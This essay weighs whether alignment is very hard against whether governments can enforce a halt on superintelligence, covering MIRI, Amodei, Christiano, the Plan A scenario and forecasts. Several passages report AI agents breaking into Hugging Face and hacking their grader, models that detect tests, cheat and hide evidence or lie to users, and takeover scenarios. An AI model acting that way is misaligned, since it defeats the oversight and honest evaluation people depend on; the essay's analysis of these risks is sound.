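# Believing AI alignment is very hard while expecting governance to succeed

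## Two questions: can AI be aligned, and can governments stop it?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, though several companies are openly trying. Some researchers think the first company to succeed will not know how to align it, and that everyone will die as a result.

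Technical pessimists expect that nobody will solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Some have turned to politics, believing that governments could stop companies from building superintelligence for as long as alignment remains unsolved. The best-known people who hold both views are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

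### What the companies are building

Writers differ on how capable an AI must be to count as dangerous, which matters to anyone drafting a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares mean a machine "smarter than humanity collectively", a phrase from their book that Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets a lower threshold. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. But the computers that trained it could also run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the two descriptions may differ little in practice.

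Today's leading systems grew out of large language models. To make one, engineers arrange billions of numbers, the model's "weights", in a repetitive mathematical structure, then run an optimisation algorithm over trillions of words to refine them. This training takes months and a great deal of compute, meaning the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Companies keep buying more compute because it is a fairly dependable way to get a better model. As developers add compute and training tasks, their systems get predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill that anyone can measure. Researchers call this pattern the scaling laws, and Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document it.

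High costs keep the number of leading AI companies small. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged in September 2026 that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominated the frontier (the most capable models of the day) and that others would struggle to catch up. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to Rodriguez in *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. This is partly because Chinese companies have found ways to train models for less money. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, it claimed to have spent $6 million on training, while American firms were spending tens of millions. People who want to restrict AI focus on chips because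 a few owners hold most of them, but China's shortage of chips has held it back less than one would expect from the gap in computing power.

### Why some researchers fear extinction

The argument that AI would cause human extinction starts from how little anyone understands about what happens inside a trained model. A programmer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion weights and work out what behaviour they produce. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted".

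Stockfish, a chess program, has no feelings about chess, but it defends its pieces and lays traps whatever its opponent does, so "wanting to win" is a fair description of how it behaves. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject that MIRI reposted in August 2025, argues that this kind of persistence is nearly inseparable from solving long and difficult problems. A system that gives up when something blocks its plan will not finish a large engineering project. AI companies want systems that can finish such projects, and train them accordingly.

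Training an AI to produce good results need not give it the goal its trainers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but humans ended up craving ice cream. Similarly, a model rewarded for being helpful could acquire a different aim that leads to helpful behaviour in training but not in other situations. If the model were also far more capable than people, its makers would struggle to correct the mistake. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, keeps the same aim and controls more resources. A capable system with the wrong aim would therefore tend to resist correction and take what humans need to live, even without malice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win the resulting conflict easily, because machines can think faster than people and copy themselves in minutes.

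Kraus thinks this case is vivid but unproven. Unlike AI development, evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, run tests and make changes. Intelligence is also not the same as power, and a clever system might still fail to steal its own weights or start a pandemic if companies and laboratories tightened their security. People might also use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Kraus holds that nobody yet knows whether alignment is easy, and he does not claim that these points show it is.

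Estimates of the danger differ widely, partly because they measure different events under different conditions. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a training technique that was key to ChatGPT. In lectures in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he means that AI systems control what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, though perhaps not everyone.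 He also says that no such number rests on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past cases, so each is one person's opinion.

The worry became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but thinks a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. The incident is good evidence that current training can produce agents that chase a score by unauthorised means, but much weaker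 evidence about whether developers can train this behaviour out before the systems become far stronger. Pessimists and their critics disagree about that second question.

### Halting, pausing and pacing

A halt is an internationally enforced stop, of any length, to work towards superintelligence. A pause is a halt that its backers intend to be temporary. Politicians do not always distinguish between the terms. In November 2026, in a single sentence quoted by Common Dreams, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence. Others want outright prohibition. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

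In a strategy update that January, MIRI (2024) said it would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. MIRI intends this very long halt to be temporary, because it would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

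Amodei's proposal, which he calls pacing, is weaker than any of these. Companies would keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up and for outside evaluators to check it. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though only the first objection concerns what governments are able to do.

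### Four combinations of answers

The technical question is whether anyone will know how to control a superintelligence by the time companies are able to build one. The political question is whether governments can keep companies from building it until someone knows how to control it. The questions are connected because a halt would give researchers more time to work on alignment, though it would not make the problem easier. A person can therefore think alignment is hopeless at the present pace but quite possible after several decades.

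Several of the people in the table have changed their minds, so each entry carries a date.

| | Governments can stop or hold back superintelligence | Governments cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody will solve alignment in time** | MIRI, January 2024: alignment research is too slow to prevent extinction, but a shift in public debate has made it more likely that governments could act. | Yudkowsky, April 2022, as Kraus quotes him: humanity will not solve alignment "or even try very hard", and survival is "unattainable". |
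| **Someone may solve alignment in time** | Christiano, November 2026: the existing fixes are promising but partial, and slowing down while security and governance improve could lower the risk. | Amodei, November 2026: developers can build AI safely, whereas a stop is infeasible and authoritarian states must not get there first. |

The table simplifies these positions. Yudkowsky's entry comes from a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The post was a general declaration of defeat, which implied pessimism about governments too. By 2023 he no longer fit that cell, as he was calling in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, though he remained as pessimistic about alignment as before. MIRI's position is also more guarded than its place in the table suggests. It thought government action had become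 more possible, but in the same update it rated such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", though less unlikely than any other plan it knew of.

Amodei's views have also changed, though he remains in the same cell. In January 2026 he favoured limited rules, with much stronger action only if better evidence of imminent danger emerged. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so his answer to the political question depends partly on his answer to the technical one.

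Christiano fits his cell least well and belongs somewhere near the middle of the table. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Patel (2026) summarises him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while speeding up AI research. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Someone confident on both counts would have less reason to write about either, which may be why that cell is hard to fill.

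### Why the two kinds of pessimism seem to belong together

People often expect, reasonably, that anyone who despairs of alignment will despair of governments as well. Some of the despair about alignment is about people. Yudkowsky's complaint in 2022 was partly that humanity would not try, and in the online supplement to their book he and Soares write that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", which suggests it would also struggle to agree on a treaty. Short deadlines hurt diplomats as much as researchers. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and governments rarely negotiate anything important that quickly. Rivalry also makes both problems harder, because it gives companies a reason to rush safety work and governments a reason to let them.

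Aligning a superintelligence is a different kind of problem from stopping one, however. Alignment requires a discovery that nobody has made, about systems whose inner workings nobody can interpret, and MIRI's researchers think the solution would have to work on the first critical try. Stopping a superintelligence from being built requires governments to be willing to ban something expensive and check each other's compliance. A person can doubt that scientists will make the discovery without having a settled view on whether governments will act.

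News can also push the two estimates in opposite directions. MIRI reports that in 2023 its hope of a timely technical solution fell, while the public response to warnings about extinction raised its hope of a political one. This leaves open whether MIRI was consistent in drawing both conclusions. One commenter on MIRI's update wrote that their support for government intervention depends heavily on the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. That premise is a reason to want a halt, but it isn't evidence about whether governments would impose one.

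### Enforceable, attainable and likely

The word "can" in the table covers three claims that need different evidence. A halt is enforceable if it would work once the major powers wanted it. It is attainable if they could realistically come to want it. It is likely if it will probably happen, which is a stronger claim than either of the others.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government. In an October 2026 interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. But the brothers expect a rogue-AI disaster with a large death toll, and expect President Trump to then deal directly with Xi Jinping, China's leader. They think a deal between the two leaders is attainable, and even likely after a catastrophe,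 but that nobody could enforce it with today's tools, because the United States does not yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped.

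## How hard alignment is said to be, and how long a halt would have to last

Whether anyone could enforce a halt depends partly on how long it has to last, and that depends on why alignment is hard. Technical pessimists disagree about this. Some think researchers are too slow. Others think that people will get only one attempt, that people of today's intelligence should not make it, or that alignment is impossible. A halt might need to last only a few decades if the research is slow, but it would have to be permanent if alignment is impossible.

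### A field that is too slow

MIRI wrote in January 2024 that alignment research would probably not prevent extinction because it was progressing too slowly relative to AI development. The previous autumn, it had polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would arrive. Their median forecast was nine years. MIRI thought the alignment field knew far less than it needed to, and that most people in the field worked on side issues or on versions of the problem that assume the hard parts away. MIRI's researchers were no more hopeful in May 2025, when Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the field did not know how to give AI systems goals compatible with human survival.

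This is the mildest kind of technical pessimism, because more time would help. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's technical governance team draft a treaty to provide that time. They want it to cover every country. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

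The treaty would have to cover research as well as chips, especially if it lasted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as training methods improve, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate a model would need about 240 times less computation after five years, and eventually a home computer would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved as much computation as about two years of usual progress. Inspectors who only monitored data centres would gradually miss more of the dangerous training, so the draft bans research that would bring superintelligence closer.

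Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. A five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, they write, but it might not be enough. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would plan for a long halt that governments could shorten if the problem turned out to be easy. They suggest these conditions for ending it: an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years, agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Before ending the halt, governments might also want to deal with mass unemployment or the concentration of power, so it could outlast the technical problem by several years.

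### One attempt

Yudkowsky gives a different reason for pessimism in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that people will get one attempt at aligning a system able to kill everyone, and that engineers rarely succeed at anything difficult when they get only one attempt.

His best example is NASA's Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew they could not repair it in person, so they built it to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive a fix, and nobody made contact with it again. NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it would have entered orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour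 leaked into its pipes during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant physics very well, but it could not have reproduced the eleven-month flight in a vacuum chamber on Earth.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are worse off. They can only experiment safely on systems too weak to kill everyone, then hope their methods still work on one that could. A system that reasons well will also recognize the difference. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a thief can work out which sum is worth stealing. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers learn something from weaker systems, and denies ever saying they need a perfect mathematical theory. He thinks they understand AI far less well than NASA understood space, and that what they learn will not be enough.

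One commenter on *Irretrievability* argued that the essay gives no way to estimate how much of what researchers learn from weaker AI would carry over to stronger AI. The commenter also pointed out that developers may hand much of the safety work to earlier AI systems, which makes it unclear which moment counts as the first critical attempt. The first point is a good one, because failed space probes show that careful testing can miss something fatal, but not how often it would with AI. Nobody can measure that directly without running the dangerous test.

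If a single failure would be irreversible, a halt has to work everywhere. Yudkowsky writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a data centre in Iceland could end the world as easily as one in America. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would save no one and would only slightly delay everyone's death. He would set the legal limit well short of superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further developers can safely go.

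The halt also becomes harder to end. Scher and colleagues want years of successful alignment work before lifting it, but all of that work would be on weaker systems. If Yudkowsky is right, that record alone could not justify lifting the halt. Governments would also need a well-understood reason to expect the methods to keep working on a far more capable system. Yudkowsky does not say how many years that would take, and there is no obvious way to guess.

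### Waiting for cleverer people

According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity should enhance its intelligence before trying to solve alignment, and then leave the problem to the enhanced people. One route they have in mind is uploading, or running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Their colleagues at MIRI have varying levels of hope about this.

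A halt for this purpose would still have to cover every country, but its length would depend on biologists or neuroscientists rather than computer scientists. It would have to last until they had made people much cleverer and those people had solved alignment. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for *Palladium* magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) estimates that, on wildly optimistic assumptions, the technology would take 25 years to develop and the first enhanced children would need another 25 to grow up and start work. That would mean a fifty-year ban, but he thinks a century or several centuries more likely. Uploading adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, though it would need breakthroughs of its own. Yudkowsky's plan also requires the cleverer people to be humbler or more careful, and Landau-Taylor sees no reason to expect that they would be.

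Unenhanced people may be able to solve alignment. A commenter on MIRI's update thought they might do it within ten years, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach and many of those shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared this to the late nineteenth century, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. The example shows that a stuck field can move suddenly, but alignment may not be that kind of problem, and nobody can plan a treaty around a breakthrough they can't predict. Still, if so few people have tried, their failure is weak evidence that others would fail too.

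### If nobody can ever succeed

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that humanity cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that anyone who could handle that could also handle the easier cases. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend years on it, but he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that this one is. He concludes that developers can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that safer is not good enough when everyone's life is at stake.

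Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, uses the word "impossible" more loosely. He says he has only ever meant "I can't see any way to do that", not that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility. Someone might still find a way to do something that is impossible in this weaker sense, so even a temporary halt could be worth having.

Other writers have tried to show that control must fail for physical reasons. Machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves would change over time, and the parts that survived would be those that helped create the conditions hardware needs, which differ from those human bodies need. No control system could detect and correct every effect of the machines on the outside world, so the environment would gradually become unliveable. One reader replied that a well-aligned superintelligence would foresee and prevent this. Defenders of the argument answered that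 the world is too complicated for any machine to predict well enough. The dispute depends on how much prediction and control would be enough, which neither side has calculated.

Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee safety, it doesn't follow that disaster is likely. He would answer that partial safety means nothing when the worst outcome is extinction. But many people who would refuse a one-in-ten chance of extinction might accept one in a billion, particularly if superintelligence could also protect them from other dangers. A proof that perfect safety is impossible doesn't show which of those risks they face.

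If he is right, and if only perfect safety is acceptable, a halt must bind everyone permanently. The only research result that could end it is a refutation of his argument. MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, so it could not accept a permanent halt as a success, even though the treaty might look the same as a temporary one for the first fifty years.

### The odds of lasting long enough

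The longer a halt has to last, the more likely it is to collapse too early. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it has the same chance of collapsing every year, and that a successful secret project counts as a collapse. If the yearly chance is *p*, the halt survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3% a year, it has a 54% chance of lasting 20 years and a 22% chance of lasting 50. At 10% a year, it has a 12% chance of lasting 20 years.

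| How long the halt must last | 1% yearly chance of collapse | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 20 years | 82% | 54% | 12% |
| 50 years | 61% | 22% | 0.5% |
| 100 years | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |

A fairly fragile treaty could therefore be enough for a short pause. Even with a 10% yearly chance of collapse, it would have at least an 80% chance of lasting the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A pause long enough for human enhancement would need a far more stable treaty. To have an even chance of lasting Landau-Taylor's optimistic fifty years, the treaty would need a yearly chance of collapse of about 1.4%, and to last a century, about 0.7%.

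The halt only has to outlast the research. Suppose researchers also have a steady yearly chance of solving alignment. Their chance of finishing before the halt collapses is then roughly their yearly chance of success divided by the sum of the two yearly chances. If both are 3%, they have a 50% chance of finishing in time. If alignment is harder and their yearly chance is only 1%, that falls to about 25%. If alignment is impossible, the halt provides only extra years of life, about 33 on average, though these would still matter a great deal to the people who lived them.

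The danger would change from year to year. Inspectors might improve, but cheaper training would give them more to inspect. Suspicion could also end the treaty. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders who fear that a covert project is close to superintelligence and wonder whether to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

Governments have kept agreements going for this long before. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons. The treaty survived those failures and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, whereas Scher and colleagues think a halt on superintelligence could not survive even one. If a single failure would end the halt, the treaty's record makes a 3% yearly risk look optimistic.

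### What current AI systems show

Evidence about how hard alignment is comes mostly from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still cannot solve problems that should be easier. Users can get round a model's rules with carefully written requests, known as jailbreaks. In 2025, models also lied to their users and found unintended ways to score well on tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. The argument is that developers who cannot prevent this are unlikely to control a system cleverer than they are.

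Later evidence from 2026 is more worrying. In April, Yudkowsky noted that the latest models usually detect when they are being tested. Some have written code that cheats on a test and then removed the evidence. That summer, OpenAI's agents went well outside their authorised scope in the Hugging Face break-in. These incidents bear on his argument about having one attempt, because safety tests are less informative if a system can detect the test and hide what it did.

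Optimists can point to real progress too. Early language models just continued whatever text they received. Developers then trained them on people's ratings of their answers, which turned them into assistants that follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. Optimists also argue that jailbreaks are weak evidence about alignment, because a well-meaning human assistant can fall for a trick too. That is a reasonable argument about jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to a model that cheats without being tricked. Christiano, who helped invent this method of training on ratings, still regards the available fixes as partial.

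On this evidence, the claim that the field is too slow looks plausible. Developers have made models more useful and better behaved in ordinary use, but not reliable, and the models keep getting more capable. The stronger claims have much less support. A model that cheats on a test shows that present methods are inadequate, but not that unenhanced people could never find better ones, still less that none exist.

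### Whether a halt would starve the research

Some opponents of a pause think it would make alignment harder. Engineers seldom get a complicated system right the first time, so they test it, find what is wrong and try again. A pause would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on old models. When critics made this argument in 2023, the best model was GPT-4. They considered it well aligned and expected researchers to learn little more from it. They also pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no powerful general model to study and relied heavily on theory and toy experiments. The critics thought most of that work came to nothing.

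The critics add that modern AI should be easier to align than a child or an animal, because developers can read and change every number in an artificial network, while nobody can read every connection in a brain. Developers' training methods also adjust all of those numbers towards better behaviour. Scher and colleagues reply that having access to the numbers doesn't mean understanding them, since nobody can adjust them by hand to give a model a chosen goal.

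A badly designed pause could also end with a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If chips' performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, its historical rate, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended, and might reach dangerous systems with little time to test intermediate ones. A treaty that also restricted chips and research could reduce this problem, but it would cost more and be harder to maintain.

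Yudkowsky responds to calls for more testing by arguing that researchers would learn only about systems that cannot kill everyone, and would have to guess how those lessons apply to one that can. His argument doesn't show that the tests are useless, and someone who expects most lessons to carry over will still want them.

The critics' own argument now also supports the other side. GPT-4 may have left researchers with little to fix, but the models of 2025 and 2026, which Scher and colleagues would let people keep using, cheat, lie and misbehave often enough to occupy researchers for years. A more serious difficulty is that alignment research often makes models more capable too, so a strict ban on improving AI could stop some of the work the halt was meant to allow.

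A quicker plan is to pause briefly and have AI systems do the alignment research. Christiano has some hope for this, and Anthropic is working towards it. OpenAI set up a team to do it but later disbanded the team. Scher and colleagues think the plan might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but would not rely on it. The first systems capable of the research might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. Developers would also need to know either that the systems were trying to help, or that they could get honest work out of systems that weren't. If they could establish either, a few years might be enough, and the case for a halt of several decades would be much weaker.

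The worry that a halt would starve research matters most to people who think the field is too slow, because they are relying on researchers to make progress during the halt. It matters much less to Soares and Yudkowsky, who would rather people at today's level of intelligence did not work on the problem.

### What the time is for

Landau-Taylor complains that supporters of a halt assume people will make wiser decisions if they have more time, without explaining why. He thinks American institutions have been getting worse, so delaying superintelligence by five or ten years would leave the decision to less competent institutions. He would rather people spent their careers repairing governments, universities and companies, which would be useful whenever superintelligence came, and even if it never did.

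He allows one exception, Yudkowsky's plan to wait for human enhancement. He thinks the plan is impractical and would take away far too much freedom, but accepts that it would help if all its assumptions were true. He believed only Yudkowsky supported it, though MIRI also names Soares in its footnote.

Most supporters of a halt have a simpler answer: researchers would use the time to study alignment. Landau-Taylor's point about declining institutions doesn't really answer this, because a discovery that a mathematician makes under a bad government will still be there when a better government takes over. His point is stronger when applied to the halt itself. Governments would have to keep inspecting, resist the temptation to cheat and eventually decide when to end the halt, and declining governments would do all of this worse. In the table, this would mean that the yearly chance of collapse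 keeps rising.

Scher and colleagues would also use the time to prepare for a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, because it could give a handful of people enormous power. They think leaders would want at least several years to work out how to prevent that. Better institutions are therefore one purpose of a halt. Landau-Taylor would put them first, but the two aims are compatible, and a government good at one would probably be good at the other.

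Even if researchers solved alignment, governments might not realise it. In a footnote to its 2024 update, MIRI admits that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to resume development. One commenter on the update worried about "fake progress" that most people could not tell from real progress. Companies would have a strong incentive to present partial results as a solution, and experts who disagree about alignment now might well disagree about whether someone had solved it.

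Soares's proposal is partly a response to this. MIRI argues that regulators would find it easier to judge whether human enhancement or brain emulation had worked, and that mistakes would be much less dangerous than mistakes with superintelligence. But somebody would still have to decide when the enhanced researchers had solved alignment, and the regulators might be no better able to check their work. They could use up humanity's only attempt by lifting the halt too early, but waiting for certainty would mean keeping the treaty in force for longer, with another chance of collapse every year.

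## Enforceable, attainable or likely: what advocates of a halt expect

Few people who campaign for a halt have published odds of getting one, and those who have put the odds well below even. They are much more confident that a halt would work if the major powers wanted it, or that leaders who understood the danger would want it. A person can believe both and still expect no treaty.

### Could anyone enforce it?

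The most detailed estimates concern a plan somewhat milder than MIRI's. In July 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors released AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a deal called Plan A. The United States and China would inspect each other's data centres and forbid AI systems from rapidly improving themselves. Companies could keep improving their models until the mid-2030s, when the models would match top human experts. The full halt would begin only then, with both countries holding models at that level while researchers worked on alignment. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

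In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains why its authors think the two governments could enforce the deal. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, and most existing chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. The monitoring equipment needs another year or two of development, which fits the Harris brothers' doubts about today's tools.

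The missing 1.5% might still be enough for a secret project. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), someone writing as one of the plan's authors estimated that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, and around a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected by 2040. That 10% estimate comes from a model that assumes both governments have already made the deal, so it has no bearing on whether they would.

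A complete shutdown might make secret AI projects a greater risk. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that if everyone else stood still, a large secret project would eventually build something dangerous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Scher (2025) uses past arms control treaties as models for a halt, but acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

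Yudkowsky and Soares would back the inspectors with force. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they write that the treaty's members might have to attack a country that insisted on building superintelligence. They cite as a precedent the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. The strike shows that a great power will sometimes use force to stop a weaker country from building a weapon, but it does not show what anyone could do if the United States or China broke the treaty.

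A deal could also collapse openly, which the commenter thought much more likely than a successful secret project. They gave Plan A about a 50% chance of dissolving or degrading badly before 2040, which works out to 6% or 7% a year over ten or eleven years. At that rate, a halt would have roughly a one-in-four chance of lasting twenty years and a 3% or 4% chance of lasting fifty.

Astral Codex Ten gives two precedents for the worry that agreements won't last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore proposes finishing the alignment work within a decade or so, using AI systems as researchers. It also describes a "Plan S", a near-total shutdown much closer to what MIRI wants. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would have a strong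 reason to favour something like it if he were convinced that deals could stay stable for decades. He and MIRI agree that developers are moving far too fast, so much of their disagreement is about how long governments can keep to an agreement.

### Could leaders come to want one?

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether world leaders will come to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they write that stopping the race is not unrealistic if leaders do believe it. They reason that a leader who expected to die as a result would have nothing to gain from cheating, and point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons.

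The claim that governments would stop superintelligence if they understood it is a conditional forecast. Leaving aside halts that governments might impose for other reasons, the chance of a halt is the chance that leaders come to believe the danger is real, multiplied by the chance that they would then act. Someone who puts the chance of belief at 10% and the chance of action given belief at 90% would put the chance of a halt at 9%. They could sincerely make the conditional claim while also saying that governments probably won't stop superintelligence.

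The condition is also demanding. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless leader might gamble on a 95% chance of wealth and power against a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, so leaders would have to accept something close to their own near-certainty of death. Hinton knows the subject well, and his estimate is only 10–20%. A leader who agreed with him might want a halt, or might decide that losing the race to a rival was worse.

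The conditional forecast becomes true by definition if any leader who builds superintelligence counts as someone who didn't understand the threat, because no behaviour could then prove it wrong. Testing the forecast would require evidence of what leaders believed that didn't depend on what they later did, such as their private conversations with advisers.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even an unconvinced leader would probably not risk trying to build superintelligence if the United States, China, Russia and several other powers all made clear that they would treat an attempt as a threat to their own survival. This requires the strongest countries to believe in the danger, but not every country.

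Tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of presidents, AI companies and AI systems, offer some evidence about how leaders might behave. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his group had run about a hundred. Most begin a few months before companies automate AI research and cover roughly a year. The United States and China usually race each other, and superintelligence usually exists by the end.

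In these games, the players in charge of countries often let things get out of hand until an incident, typically something like an AI escaping from its data centre. They then cooperate to shut everything down, usually too late. Three or four games ended with most of the world's data centres closed under an international agreement, a government running a small secret project, and a rogue AI hiding from the police on scattered laptops.

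In about ten of the games, the organisers told players at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. These games went better on average, but in about two of them players restricted compute so tightly that they made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over.

These games are weak evidence about real presidents. Players know in advance what the catastrophe is, and the organisers decide how close it is when play begins. Still, the games show that a halt depends on when leaders come to want one, as well as whether they do. A government might become willing to stop in 2031, after a frightening accident, but a company might already have built superintelligence in 2030.

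Mowshowitz takes some hope from Covid. In January 2020 almost nobody would have predicted months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in government handouts, but both soon happened. He concludes that a policy can look hopelessly naive until the reasons for it become compelling, and then be adopted quickly. That seems right about domestic policy, but each government could impose a lockdown on its own, whereas a halt needs the agreement of rivals who may not be frightened at the same time or by the same amount.

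The review *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026) is more hopeful than most. It argues, with low confidence, that warning signs are arriving at roughly the rate needed to scare governments into a deal. It compares the present with the late 1940s, when the Baruch Plan proposed putting atomic energy under international control. In its view, that plan was not hopelessly far from working, and the United States and China are now further from a cold war than the great powers were then. It also acknowledges that governments took a long time to reach any nuclear agreement, which matters more if superintelligence is only a few years away.

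### What odds do people give?

Published forecasts cover several kinds of agreement. The weakest appears in *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), a question on Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' predictions. Any treaty that controls or monitors AI development would count, even if companies could keep building superintelligence under it.

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires much more. Governments would have to impose binding limits on the most capable AI systems, with real means of enforcing them. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all take part, or a smaller coalition must commit to stopping everyone else. A market called *AI singularity props* covers an agreement, signed before 2027 by at least the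 United States and China, to restrict frontier research because of the risk of extinction.

| Forecast and date | What would have to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | The United States and China join any treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| Manifold, March 2026 | Governments adopt an enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 | 23% |
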